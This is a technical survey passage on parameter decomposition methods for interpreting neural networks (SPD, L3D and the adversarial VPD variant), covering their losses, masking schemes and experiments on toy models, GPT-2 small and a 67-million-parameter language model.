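SPD also doesn't use gradient attributions or the number $k$. Instead, it gives each subcomponent a causal importance $g$ on each input, a score from 0 to 1 for how necessary the subcomponent is. If removing a subcomponent, wholly or partly, doesn't change the output, its importance should be 0. Measuring importance directly would take too many runs, so SPD trains a small network for each subcomponent to predict it. The network's only input is the dot product of the subcomponent's reading direction with the activations entering the matrix. It has one hidden layer, with 16 neurons in most of the experiments, and a final step that clips its output to between 0 and 1.

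### Random masks

To test these predictions, SPD multiplies every subcomponent by a factor called a mask and runs the network with the altered weights. A subcomponent with importance $g$ can have any mask from $g$ to 1. The distance between those two limits is $1 - g$, so SPD draws a random number $r$ uniformly from 0 to 1 and moves that fraction of the distance up from $g$:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r$$

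With $g = 0.2$ and $r = 0.5$, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the subcomponent runs at 60% of its strength. Over many draws of $r$, the mask is spread evenly between 0.2 and 1. If $g$ is 0, the mask equals $r$, so the subcomponent can have any strength from zero to full. If $g$ is 1, the mask is always 1, and the subcomponent is unchanged from the target model.

The formula also makes the importance scores trainable. For a given $r$, a small increase in $g$ raises the mask by $1 - r$ times that amount, so training can trace an error in the output back through the masks to the networks that predict $g$. Even subcomponents with an importance of 0 take part in almost every run, so training can correct them if they are wrong. APD did not correct components outside the top $k$ in this way.

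Using $g$ itself as the mask would be simpler, but the importance networks could then do some of the computing. For example, a layer that passes two numbers on unchanged has rank two, so it should be split into two pieces, and nearly every input needs both. One could instead make many pieces, each copying a different direction around a circle, and have the importance networks switch on only the piece closest to the input. Each input would then need only one piece, but the target network does no such selection. Random masks make this split fail because they can leave the other pieces partly on. On the input (1, 0), the piece at 45 degrees adds (0.5, 0.5) at full strength, so leaving it even partly on makes the output wrong.

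For the same reason, the importance networks can in principle be arbitrarily complex. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey contrast this with activation dictionaries, where a very flexible rule for activating latents raises doubts about whether the network being studied really represents the corresponding features.

### Why any combination must work

SPD requires the output to stay roughly the same for every permitted combination of masks. Removing all the unneeded subcomponents together is only one of those combinations, and passing that test alone can be misleading.

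Suppose the rest of a network outputs 10 on some input, piece A adds 4 and piece B subtracts 4. The output is 10 with both pieces or with neither, 6 without A, and 14 without B. Both pieces would look unneeded in a test that removed them together. SPD draws a separate $r$ for each, so their strengths, $m_A$ and $m_B$, hardly ever match, and the output is off by $4(m_A - m_B)$. The mean squared error is about 2.7 if both have an importance of 0 and about 0.7 if both have an importance of 0.5. It reaches zero only when both importances are 1. In their 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues accordingly treat both pieces in such a pair as causally important.

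The strict condition matters when combining explanations of different inputs, even if two pieces, A and B, jointly do nothing on the first input. If a second input needs A but not B, an explanation of both inputs would keep A and drop B, and the output on the first input would then be 14. When the strict condition holds, adding the pieces that other inputs need does no harm, so explanations of single inputs can be combined into an explanation of the whole network.

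Networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so removing either of two parts leaves the output unchanged but removing both changes it. SPD then has to give at least one of them some importance, although the output doesn't depend on either alone. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey therefore distinguish causal importance, as they define it, from causal dependence in the usual sense.

### The losses and the exponent

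There are infinitely many combinations of masks, so SPD samples them. One random set per input at each training step turned out to be enough. The full loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p$$

The faithfulness loss works as it did in APD. The stochastic reconstruction loss masks all the matrices at once and compares the output with the target model's, using mean squared error or, for a language model, KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. This loss gives a noisy signal because every piece has a random strength. The layerwise loss therefore masks one matrix at a time, leaves the others whole and again compares the final outputs. Adding it shouldn't change which decomposition is best, because a mask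 of 1, which leaves a piece at full strength, is always allowed.

The layerwise loss requires an extra run for every matrix. A toy with three MLP layers has six matrices, so it needs seven masked runs per step. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the two losses worked better together than either alone because they cover more varied removals. To save computation, the 2026 method masks a random subset of the matrices in a single run.

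The last term, importance minimality, pushes the importances down. Without it, the importance networks could give every subcomponent an importance of 1 on every input. That would leave the weights untouched, so the reconstruction would be perfect as long as the subcomponents summed to the original weights.

The exponent $p$ determines how strongly this pressure acts on large and small scores. With $p = 2$, an importance of 1 adds 1 to the penalty and an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01, so reducing a small score to zero barely lowers the penalty. With $p = 0.4$, an importance of 0.1 adds about 0.4, and the sum comes closer to a count of the pieces in use. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used $p = 1$ for the five-feature toys and $p = 2$ for the rest. The 2026 method starts at 2, where training is easier, and steadily lowers $p$ to 0.4.

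An activation dictionary can't use an exponent above 1 in this way, because training would then favour pointless copies. Replacing one latent that has an activation of 1 with two identical latents at 0.5 would lower the sum of squares from 1 to 0.5. But if SPD splits a necessary subcomponent into two halves, the network still needs both in full, so each has an importance of 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to 2.

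### Superposition toys and shrinkage

On the toy model of superposition with five features in two dimensions, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them each came to match one column of the weight matrix, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The result was equally clean with 40 features in ten dimensions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also made a harder variant of both networks by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, between the steps that compress and restore the features. The table gives the average match between the columns of the weight matrix and the closest learned subcomponents.

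| Network | SPD: cosine similarity | SPD: length relative to target | APD: cosine similarity | APD: length relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 99.3% | 0.998 | 89% |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 101.0% | 0.996 | 94% |
| 5 features, with identity | 1.000 | 99.2% | failed | failed |
| 40 features, with identity | 1.000 | 103.1% | failed | failed |

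On the original toy models, stochastic decomposition mainly improves the lengths of the components, since APD already got their directions nearly right. APD's components were too short, a fault known as shrinkage that also affects sparse autoencoders. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute APD's shrinkage to its simplicity loss, which favoured smaller components and so worked against the faithfulness loss.

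SPD penalizes the importance scores, not the size of the weights. The penalty can shrink the scores a little, but this does less damage than shrinking the weights would, because a score only sets the lowest permitted mask. If a piece's score is 0.95 when it should be 1, a test run may weaken the piece by up to 5%.

The variant with the identity matrix tests whether SPD can handle a mechanism of rank above one. In the five-feature version, SPD found the expected seven subcomponents. Five hold the columns of the weight matrix, and the other two add up to the 2 × 2 identity matrix and are active on nearly every input. Only the sum of those two is a mechanism. Their individual directions mean nothing, since many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to the identity. In the 40-feature version, SPD split the identity matrix into ten subcomponents, equal to its rank.

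This experiment is a small check on the claim that weight components don't keep splitting as a dictionary's latents do. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey don't report results for a transcoder trained on the same layer, so the experiment supports only the part of the claim about weight components.

### The 50-neuron network again

In the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs, SPD split the matrix that leads into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each input. Each subcomponent connects its input to the same neurons as the target model does, with almost the same weights. The match was closer than APD's, and the subcomponents didn't carry parts of a second function as some of APD's components had. However, this run started with exactly 100 subcomponents for the matrix, so SPD could have used fewer but not more. This makes the count weaker evidence than the match in the weights.

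SPD also started with 100 subcomponents for the matrix that leads out of the neurons, but used only 50. Many of these were active together even when only one input was present, so Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey interpret them as one mechanism of rank 50 that carries the neurons' results onward. APD had split the same matrix into about 100 pieces, roughly one per input, which they think was a mistake caused by a badly chosen $k$.

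SPD's result is probably the better one. The 100 inputs produce overlapping patterns in only 50 neurons, so if each input had its own piece, the pieces for absent inputs would respond too. In the toy model of superposition, a ReLU removes such interference from the output, but here no nonlinearity follows the second matrix, so the interference would remain and the pieces would fail the any-combination test.

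Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say they were originally unsure whether the second matrix held one mechanism or 100, and they settled the question by looking at what SPD found, so the matrix is a poor test of SPD. The doubts that Bhagat and colleagues raised about this network also apply to both methods. SPD's pieces match the target's weights for each input, but if the network gains much of its advantage by cancelling leakage between inputs, it is misleading to say that each piece computes one ReLU function.

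### Mechanisms across two and three layers

In the next toy models, the neurons are divided among two or three MLP layers. The two-layer network has the same design as in the APD experiments. The three-layer network is new, with 102 inputs and 17 neurons in each layer. APD had struggled with networks deeper than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings.

SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix for the two-layer network and 500 for the three-layer one. These were far more than it needed, and it still found one mechanism for each input, 100 in the first network and 102 in the second. This makes up for the single-layer run, which had no spare subcomponents. The matrices leading out of the neurons again formed a single large mechanism, of rank 50 or 51, which now spanned all the layers.

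Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey conclude that SPD can identify mechanisms that span layers, but SPD itself only finds pieces of single matrices. They could group pieces from different layers because they already knew that the task consisted of 100 or 102 separate functions, and pieces active on the same input clearly belonged together.

Results on the deeper networks were also less stable because they depended on the random seed, whereas the superposition toys worked across seeds. The authors suspect unlucky starting values. In the two-layer network, the learned pieces were also slightly too strong compared with the target's weights, which didn't happen with one or three layers. The authors don't know why and suggest that the settings may not have been ideal.

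### Spurious splitting and the choice of settings

The weight on importance minimality, $\beta_3$, needs more care than the other settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey varied it on the single-layer network, giving the network one input at a time. When $\beta_3$ was too low, a single input activated many pieces of the first matrix, so the decomposition was not minimal. A middle value produced the result described above.

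When $\beta_3$ was too high, the single mechanism in the second matrix split into about 100 pieces, roughly one per input. The importance of a piece on its own input fell far below 1, and the masked network no longer reproduced the target's output well. The split matrix looks a lot like APD's answer for the same weights. A researcher who didn't know the right decomposition could mistake it for a real finding, though the low importances and poor reconstruction would be a warning.

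Bushnaq and colleagues later traced much of this splitting to a detail of the importance networks. Cutting a score off at exactly 0 removes the training signal that could raise it again, so a piece can get stuck at zero. To avoid this, SPD let scores continue below zero at a hundredth of the normal slope. A raw score of −5 became an importance of −0.05, and the mask could then be negative, which multiplied the piece by a small negative number. The original paper argued that this should be harmless for a piece with no influence on the output.

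Negative masks made training unstable. The 2026 method uses a straight-through estimator, which sets the importance to exactly 0 in the run but calculates the training signal as if the small slope were still there. The estimator passes on that signal only when the signal would raise the score, so scores don't drift further below zero. With this change, the splitting at high $\beta_3$ "largely disappears". The finding takes up a few lines of an appendix and concerns only the splitting, not the fall in importances.

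SPD is somewhat easier to tune than APD. It has no $k$ to guess, and it tolerates a wider range of values for $\beta_3$. In principle, even a tiny value above zero would be enough, but only if training had no noise, computers had unlimited precision and unused mechanisms had no effect at all on the output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey used values from 0.003 for the smallest toy to 0.000005 for the three-layer network. Part of this 600-fold difference presumably reflects the different sizes of the losses, but they also changed the learning rate, the number of starting pieces and the size of the importance networks from one toy to another. Goodfire acknowledges in its announcement that SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity".

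For networks whose correct decomposition is unknown, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey suggest ways to check the choice of $\beta_3$. At least some importances should reach 1 on most inputs, and the unmasked sum of all the pieces should perform as well as the target network. The error under random masks should be no larger than expected from the slight interference from unused mechanisms. A researcher could also insert an identity matrix into a language model and see whether SPD recovers it as one mechanism. These checks can reveal a bad setting, but several different decompositions might pass them all.

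### Grouping the pieces and moving to language models

SPD had no procedure for grouping subcomponents into full components. On the toys, the researchers grouped them by eye, using what they knew about the task. Nobody has a list of the functions a language model performs, so grouping its subcomponents would need a criterion such as the description-length formula behind APD. Bushnaq and colleagues added a clustering method in 2026 but rarely used it, because they could usually interpret single subcomponents.

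Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also doubted whether the importance networks had enough information. Each one's only input is how strongly its own subcomponent responds to the activations. If a later layer discards that response, the subcomponent is unnecessary, but its importance network can't detect this and may keep it switched on. They suggested giving the importance networks information from the whole network, as the 2026 method does. Importance minimality also adds up the scores of individual subcomponents, so a mechanism with a piece in each of two layers incurs twice the penalty of one that fits in a single matrix. SPD is therefore still biased towards mechanisms within one layer, as APD was.

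The SPD paper tested the method only on small networks built for the purpose, and Goodfire named language models as the obvious next target. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that nobody had applied SPD to a complete language model before SPD's successor appeared, and that attempts at that scale had revealed faults not seen in the toy models, including poor reconstruction under worst-case masks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, says that SPD needs less compute than APD and is less sensitive to settings, but that the scalability of parameter decomposition and the meaning of its components are still under evaluation.

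## First transformers: an induction toy and GPT-2 small

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) was the first paper to split transformers with SPD. It split a two-layer toy and part of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Some later papers cite it as Christensen and Riggs (2025), because Logan Riggs Smith also publishes as Logan Riggs. The toy gave a clean result. The GPT-2 experiment explained only two sentences, and researchers have since questioned how far to trust it.

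### Importance scores for sequences

In SPD, a small network predicts each subcomponent's causal importance from the activations at a single position. In a transformer, however, a subcomponent's importance at one token can depend on the other tokens. Christensen and Smith give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If both occurrences of "bank" enter a matrix with the same activations, each subcomponent gets the same score on both, although the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows "manager".

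Their remedy borrows the mechanism of attention itself. An attention head computes three vectors for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can see, uses softmax to turn the resulting scores into shares, and adds up the value vectors in those shares. Christensen and Smith put one small head of this kind in front of the importance networks. The importance of subcomponent $c$ at position $n$ becomes

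$$g_{c,n} = \sigma\big(\gamma_c(\bar{x}_n)\big), \qquad \bar{x}_n = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_n K^\top + r_n}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V \,\oplus\, x_n$$

Here $q_n$ is the query at position $n$, $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values of all the tokens, and $r_n$ adjusts the scores for the distance between tokens. The symbol $\oplus$ joins the result to the token's own activations $x_n$, the small network $\gamma_c$ takes the combined list as input, and $\sigma$ limits its output to roughly 0 to 1. The extra head slows training. On 1,024-token sequences, the toy decomposition ran at six steps per second, compared with nine for SPD's original version.

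Christensen and Smith kept SPD's losses and added a run in which every mask equals its subcomponent's importance. This gives a steadier training signal than random masks. They also lowered the exponent $p$ in the importance penalty from 0.9 to 0.1 during training, which brings the penalty close to a count of the subcomponents in use.

### The induction circuit

Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. In the toy task, each sequence has 64 tokens. One special token, S, appears once at a random place and again at the end, and the network must predict the token that followed the first S. A shortened example is

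dog, S, lamp, tree, S → lamp

The network has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. It needs both layers because the embedding of "lamp" contains no information about the token before it. In the first layer, "lamp" attends to the previous token and copies the information that this token was S. In the second layer, the final S attends to "lamp" because "lamp" now carries that information, and copies the identity of "lamp".

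Christensen and Smith gave each of the six query, key and value matrices 100 subcomponents. Training left 16 in use:

| Matrix | Subcomponents used | Where they are active | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer query | 1 | The token after the first S | "lamp" looks one place back |
| First-layer key | 1 | The first S, and 18% of unrelated tokens | S can be found by its position |
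| First-layer value | 1 | The first S | passes on "this was S" |
| Second-layer query | 1 | The final S | looks for a token that followed S |
| Second-layer key | 1 | The token after the first S | "lamp" can be found |
| Second-layer value | 11, about five at a time | The token after the first S | passes on "lamp" |

The last matrix probably needs more pieces because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens, and a single rank-one piece can write in only one direction.

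The subcomponents added up to the original weights almost exactly. When Christensen and Smith used the importances as masks, the predictions barely changed (KL divergence of about 0.0001). When they withheld position information from the query of the token after S, its attention to S fell from 1.0 to 0.09, so the first step depends on position. As a baseline, they simplified the network with singular value decomposition, repeatedly removing the weakest remaining piece from the matrix where the removal did the least harm. SPD reproduced the network's predictions with fewer pieces than this baseline.

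The reduced network matched the original less closely in its first-layer attention pattern, where the KL divergence was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Christensen and Smith don't explain the difference. It may be harmless, since only one token's attention matters in the first layer and a token with no active query piece spreads its attention evenly. But it shows that a reduced network can match the original's predictions without matching its internal behaviour.

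Bushnaq and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that parameter decomposition works on attention layers, which are difficult for activation dictionaries. That seems fair, although SPD needed a new importance function. The toy is a weaker test of whether SPD can separate mechanisms, because the network has only one task. Five of the six matrices need a single piece that does the same job in every sequence. So SPD mostly had to find the part of each matrix that the network uses and discard the rest, whereas a language model's matrices presumably hold many mechanisms for different inputs.

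### Golf and basketball in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using a dataset of two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model correctly predicts the last word of each. They trained the decomposition for 20,000 steps, with 768 subcomponents per matrix. Each importance network took the full activation vector at its own token as input, instead of using the new attention-based importance function, so the experiment doesn't show whether that function works on a real language model.

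Such a small dataset makes it easy to find a false explanation. A few rank-one pieces in the last layer could write "golf" or "basketball" directly into the output, and almost everything else could then look unnecessary. With more varied data, these pieces would cause large errors on other sentences. Christensen and Smith often saw a milder form of this problem, in which the last layer kept more pieces active than it should have needed, which let the other layers use very few.

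To prevent this, they added losses that mask a random subset of the decomposed layers and leave the rest of the model intact. An invented mechanism in the last layer then can't rely on the earlier layers being in their reduced form, and it may conflict with their original weights. They weighted these partial losses 100 times as heavily as the losses that mask all the layers together or one at a time.

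In total, 96 subcomponents were active on the two sentences, which Christensen and Smith describe as a 99% reduction in size from the whole model. They warn against comparing this figure with results from pruning, which deletes weights to make a network smaller, because an attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still runs and attends equally to all available tokens.

They then looked for subcomponents that were active on only one of the sentences. In the first MLP layer, they found two for Bryant, on the tokens "obe" (the end of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one for Woods, on "Woods". To test a subcomponent, they edited the original weight matrix $W$:

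$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat{u}^\top W \hat{v})\,\hat{u}\hat{v}^\top$$

The vectors $\hat{u}$ and $\hat{v}$ are the subcomponent's two directions, scaled to length one, and the term in brackets measures how strongly $W$ connects them. The edit removes that whole connection, including other subcomponents' contributions, so it tests whether the directions matter to the original model. This is slightly different from testing the effect of removing only the learned subcomponent.

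The edits made the correct sport much less likely. One edit was enough for Woods, but for Bryant the effect was greatest when Christensen and Smith edited the directions for both his first and last names, perhaps because "Kobe" alone suggests basketball, while "Tiger" usually isn't a name. The edits for each athlete had far less effect on the other athlete's sentence.

They also checked for side effects on 100 factual statements generated by GPT-5, such as "The Taj Mahal is in India", and found that the edits left unrelated examples largely unaffected. The examples they print include a tennis player and a footballer but no other golfer or basketball player. So the results don't show whether a piece holds the concept "golf", as the paper's abstract suggests, or only something about Tiger Woods.

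After the edit, the model could still complete "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods", and Christensen and Smith conclude that they had removed only the link from athlete to sport. This is weak evidence, because the prompt doesn't contain the token "Woods", so a piece that responds to that token wouldn't activate. The model would probably pass even if the edit had removed all its information about Woods. A question about where Woods was born would be a better test.

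Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the model stores these facts. Earlier research had placed such facts nearer the middle of the network, but follow-up work found that a fact can be edited in a layer that doesn't store it. Christensen and Smith support this finding by deleting the entire MLP layer in which editing the Bryant fact works best, and the model still predicts "basketball". They can't run the same test on the first MLP layer, because deleting it breaks the model. The edits show that the first MLP layer matters for both answers, but it might only recognise the names, with later layers supplying the sports.

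### What the GPT-2 test left out

The experiment left nearly all of GPT-2 small unexplained. Christensen and Smith don't list the matrices they decomposed, and the subcomponents they discuss individually are all in the first MLP layer. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the work as covering a single layer. Even if it covered every layer, it would leave most of the model unexplained, because two sentences use only a tiny fraction of what the model has learned. The remaining subcomponents make the total match the original weights, but nothing in the training pushes them toward the mechanisms that other text would use.

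Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that no one applying SPD had yet measured how well a decomposition holds up under worst-case ablations, where a search picks the most damaging masks. SPD draws its masks at random, so errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded pieces each shift an output by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Under random masks, the total error is typically about 0.03. Masks that keep all the upward pieces and remove all the downward ones produce an error of 0.5. A decomposition can therefore pass SPD's tests even if many supposedly unneeded pieces have a substantial combined effect on the output. Without a worst-case test, nobody knows whether the 96 subcomponents account for the two predictions.

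*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a separate problem caused by the tiny dataset. Two short sentences produce fewer than 20 activation vectors at any one layer, in a space of 768 dimensions. Training shapes the subcomponents' reading directions within the small subspace these vectors span, but leaves them largely arbitrary outside it. Removing a subcomponent can therefore have unpredictable effects on other text.

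Vigouroux and Sharkey saw this happen when they decomposed another 12-layer model using only two short prompts. The subcomponents reproduced the model's predictions on those prompts, but removing any of them had heavy side effects on general text. This casts some doubt on Christensen and Smith's finding of few side effects but doesn't refute it, because the model and the removal method were different. Vigouroux and Sharkey also used a much tougher check, measuring near-worst-case effects over more than 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, which could reveal damage that a hundred short facts would easily miss.

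Later work on GPT-2 small used far more data but also covered little of the model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) trained on 2 billion tokens and split only the first MLP layer's input matrix, into 24,576 pieces.

### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey had already tried another way to decompose real networks in April 2025, between APD and SPD. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, they looked for directions in parameter space that affect the outputs on some inputs but hardly at all on others. They call these directions subnetworks and the method L3D. Unlike SPD's subcomponents, a subnetwork can have a rank above one and span several matrices.

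For each input $x_i$, L3D picks another input at random and uses its output $y_r$ as a reference. It measures the distance $D$ between the network's output on $x_i$ and this reference, then computes the gradient of $D$ with respect to the weights, $\nabla_W D$. The gradient shows which small changes to the weights would move the output towards the reference or away from it. L3D learns to rebuild these gradients from a limited set of directions:

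$$\nabla_W D \approx V^{\text{out}}\, \Lambda\, V^{\text{in}}\, \nabla_W D$$

The matrix $V^{\text{in}}$ converts a gradient into one number per subnetwork. $\Lambda$ keeps the largest 10% of these numbers across a batch and sets the others to zero, and $V^{\text{out}}$ converts the result back into a gradient. The columns of $V^{\text{out}}$ are the subnetworks. This is much like training a sparse autoencoder on gradients instead of activations.

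The two-weight network from the discussion of APD computes $3x_1 + 5x_2$. On the input (1, 0), only the first weight affects the output, so the gradient points along (1, 0) or in the opposite direction. On (0, 1), it points along (0, 1) or in the opposite direction. L3D should find these two directions, and each input needs only one of them.

Chrisman and colleagues tested L3D on four toy models. In the standard toy model of superposition, with five features in two dimensions, L3D found one subnetwork per feature. The subnetworks were nearly parallel to the original weights, but the reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%. In another toy model, which mixed ten inputs through five hidden neurons, the error was 6.4%, and the mixing coefficients inferred from the subnetworks correlated closely with the true ones ($r^2 = 0.92$). L3D also recovered groups of five inputs that always occurred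 together.

The hardest toy model squared each of five inputs using four hidden layers. L3D again found a subnetwork for each input, but the error was 32%, partly because the 10% setting allowed only half a subnetwork per input on average. Moving the weights along one subnetwork's direction mainly changed the matching output, though large moves also affected other outputs.

The real networks were TinyStories-8M, a small language model trained on simple children's stories, and MobileNetV3-small, an image classifier. Chrisman and colleagues decomposed one block of each (an attention block in the language model) into 100 subnetworks. Many of the language model's subnetworks had a recognisable role, such as predicting "you" after "Thank" or a character's name after "Lily and". But the error was 40%, and the training texts were only 16 tokens long. The image classifier had a lower error, 23%,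 but 40% of its subnetworks were never used and many of the rest were harder to interpret. Chrisman and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they chose the number of subnetworks and their ranks fairly arbitrarily.

L3D is not parameter-faithful because its subnetworks don't add up to the network's weights. In the two-weight example, APD's components are (3, 0) and (0, 5), while L3D gives only the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), without the sizes 3 and 5. It is also equally likely to return a direction or its opposite. One therefore can't run the network on a few subnetworks alone, or remove the unneeded ones to check whether the output stays the same.

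A gradient also shows what the output is sensitive to, which may differ from what the network has learned. If the second weight were 0 instead of 5, the network would ignore $x_2$. Yet on the input (0, 1), changing that weight would still change the output, so L3D could report a subnetwork for a computation the network doesn't perform. A decomposition that has to add up to the weights would have nothing to assign to that computation. Like APD, L3D also relies on small changes, and Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that such local estimates may fail for some circuits.

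## A whole language model of 67 million parameters

The GPT-2 experiment explained two sentences. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, using the same broad range of text they had trained it on, a subset of a large public collection called the Pile. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD already referred to the first method. VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and causal importances, but it also searches for the masks that most damage the model's output.

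### Why random masks were not enough

Random masks had worked well on toy networks. On language models, however, Bushnaq and colleagues found that a decomposition trained only with random masks could predict worse than random guessing when a search picked the masks. A mask can weaken a subcomponent only as far as that subcomponent's importance score allows, so these failures meant that the scores were wrong for at least some combinations of subcomponents.

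The problem gets worse as the number of pieces grows. The earlier example had 100 unneeded pieces, with a typical error of 0.03 under random masks and 0.5 under the worst ones. With 10,000, the errors are about 0.3 and 50.

Random masks also almost never test the model with all the unneeded pieces removed together, even though an explanation that lists only the needed pieces relies on that case. Each piece's random number $r$ lies anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average over 10,000 pieces is nearly always between 0.49 and 0.51, and the unneeded pieces as a group run at about half strength.

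A control run fits this account. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the main decomposition without the search for harmful masks, changing nothing else. The version trained with the search predicted text much better overall, and the difference was largest when $r$ was small and the unneeded pieces were almost gone.

### Searching for harmful masks

VPD uses the same formula for masks as SPD, $m = g + (1 - g)\,r$, where $g$ is the importance of a subcomponent. It draws some values of $r$ at random and finds others by gradient ascent. The search runs the masked network, calculates how a slight increase in each $r$ would change the error, and moves every $r$ a small step in the direction that increases the error. It then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, and repeats.

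In the earlier example of cancelling pieces, piece A adds 4 to an output of 10 and piece B subtracts 4. Suppose both have an importance of 0 and the search starts with $r$ at 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so the output is 10.4. Raising $r$ for A and lowering it for B increases the error, so the search continues until A is at full strength and B is gone, and the output is 14. As before, raising both importances to 1 prevents this.

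Every step of the search requires another run of the network, so a thorough search at each training step would be too slow. Bushnaq and colleagues instead carry the values of $r$ over from one training step to the next and update them three times per step. A batch has 64 texts of 512 tokens each, and each of these 32,768 positions has its own set of values. The text at a position changes at every training step, and each update moves a value by roughly 0.01, so going from 0 to 1 takes about 30 training steps and as many different texts. The values should therefore settle on masks that do harm on texts in general, rather than only on one particular text.

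The risk of this shortcut is that the decomposition could learn to keep the persistent masks at a setting where small changes no longer increase the loss, making the training loss look better than it should. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore run a new search with more steps on every batch. All the texts in the batch share the same values of $r$, which again limits how far the search can exploit accidents of a single text. They don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, but they have no firm rule for how much resistance is enough.

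At the end of training, the KL divergence from the target model's predictions was 0.57 under the persistent masks and 0.93 under masks found by a new search. The persistent masks had evidently missed some harmful combinations, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the training loss masks only a random selection of the matrices at each token, while the new search presumably masks them all.

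### Five losses and a remainder

The complete loss, with the weights used for this model, is

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}} + 0.0002\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^7\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The first term measures how far the masked network's predictions are from the target's under harmful masks, and the second measures the same thing under random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues keep the random masks mainly because training can stall early without them. The random masks also stop training from improving the worst cases while making ordinary ones worse. The importance term is SPD's penalty on the scores.

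The last term concerns whatever the subcomponents leave out. For each weight matrix $W^l$, Bushnaq and colleagues define a Delta-component as the difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents:

$$\Delta^l = W^l - \sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top$$

Adding the Delta-component back makes the total exactly equal to the original weights. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* lists this exact sum among the properties that VPD's pieces should have.

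Such a remainder could hide everything the method failed to explain. VPD therefore fixes the importance of all Delta-components at zero, which lets the masked runs weaken or remove them. The search for harmful masks covers them too. If they contained something the model needed, the predictions in those runs would get worse. Unlike subcomponents, they can have a rank above one, so the term $\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$ also penalises their size.

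In some matrices the remainder is probably unavoidable. Each query and key matrix has 768 rows and columns but started with only 512 subcomponents, and 512 rank-one pieces can't add up to a matrix of rank 768. If the trained matrix has full rank, the Delta-component must hold the rest.

### A penalty on pieces with several jobs

The frequency term is new. SPD was based on the assumption that a rank-one piece was simple enough, but one such piece can hold two unrelated mechanisms. For example, if one mechanism reads from (1, 0) and another from (0, 1), and both write to (3, 1), their sum reads from (1, 1) and writes to (3, 1), so it is also rank-one. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where certain subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, one when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

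The importance penalty gives no reason to separate the two. Let $s_c$ be the sum of a subcomponent's importances over a batch of $N$ tokens, each raised to the power $p$ as in SPD. If every importance is 0 or 1, $s_c$ is simply the number of tokens that need the subcomponent. The two penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

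Suppose that 500 tokens need one piece, and that it is split into two pieces, each needed by a different 250 of those tokens. Before the division by $N$, the importance penalty stays at 500, but the frequency penalty falls by 11%, from 500 × log₂ 501, or about 4,484, to 2 × 250 × log₂ 251, or about 3,986.

If all 500 tokens needed both halves, splitting would double both penalties, so the frequency term shouldn't break up a true single mechanism. With the penalty coefficients used for this model, splitting lowers the combined penalty only if fewer than about 44 of the 500 tokens need both halves.

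Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the logarithm, based on description length. Storing a subcomponent with limited precision introduces a small error on every token that needs it, so subcomponents used more often must be stored more precisely to keep the total error below a given limit. If the error per token grows with the square of the rounding, a subcomponent used four times as often needs one extra bit for each of its numbers. But they say they chose this form of the penalty largely because it worked in experiments, and they aren't confident it is the best one.

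### One network to score every piece

VPD replaces SPD's many small importance networks with a single transformer. The transformer receives the activations entering all 24 decomposed matrices at every token and returns an importance score for every subcomponent at each token.

It can also use later words to compute a score. This makes sense because removing a piece at one token may change the predictions at later tokens, which can use the piece's result through attention. In the sentence about the river bank, for example, how much the first "bank" matters depends partly on what comes after it.

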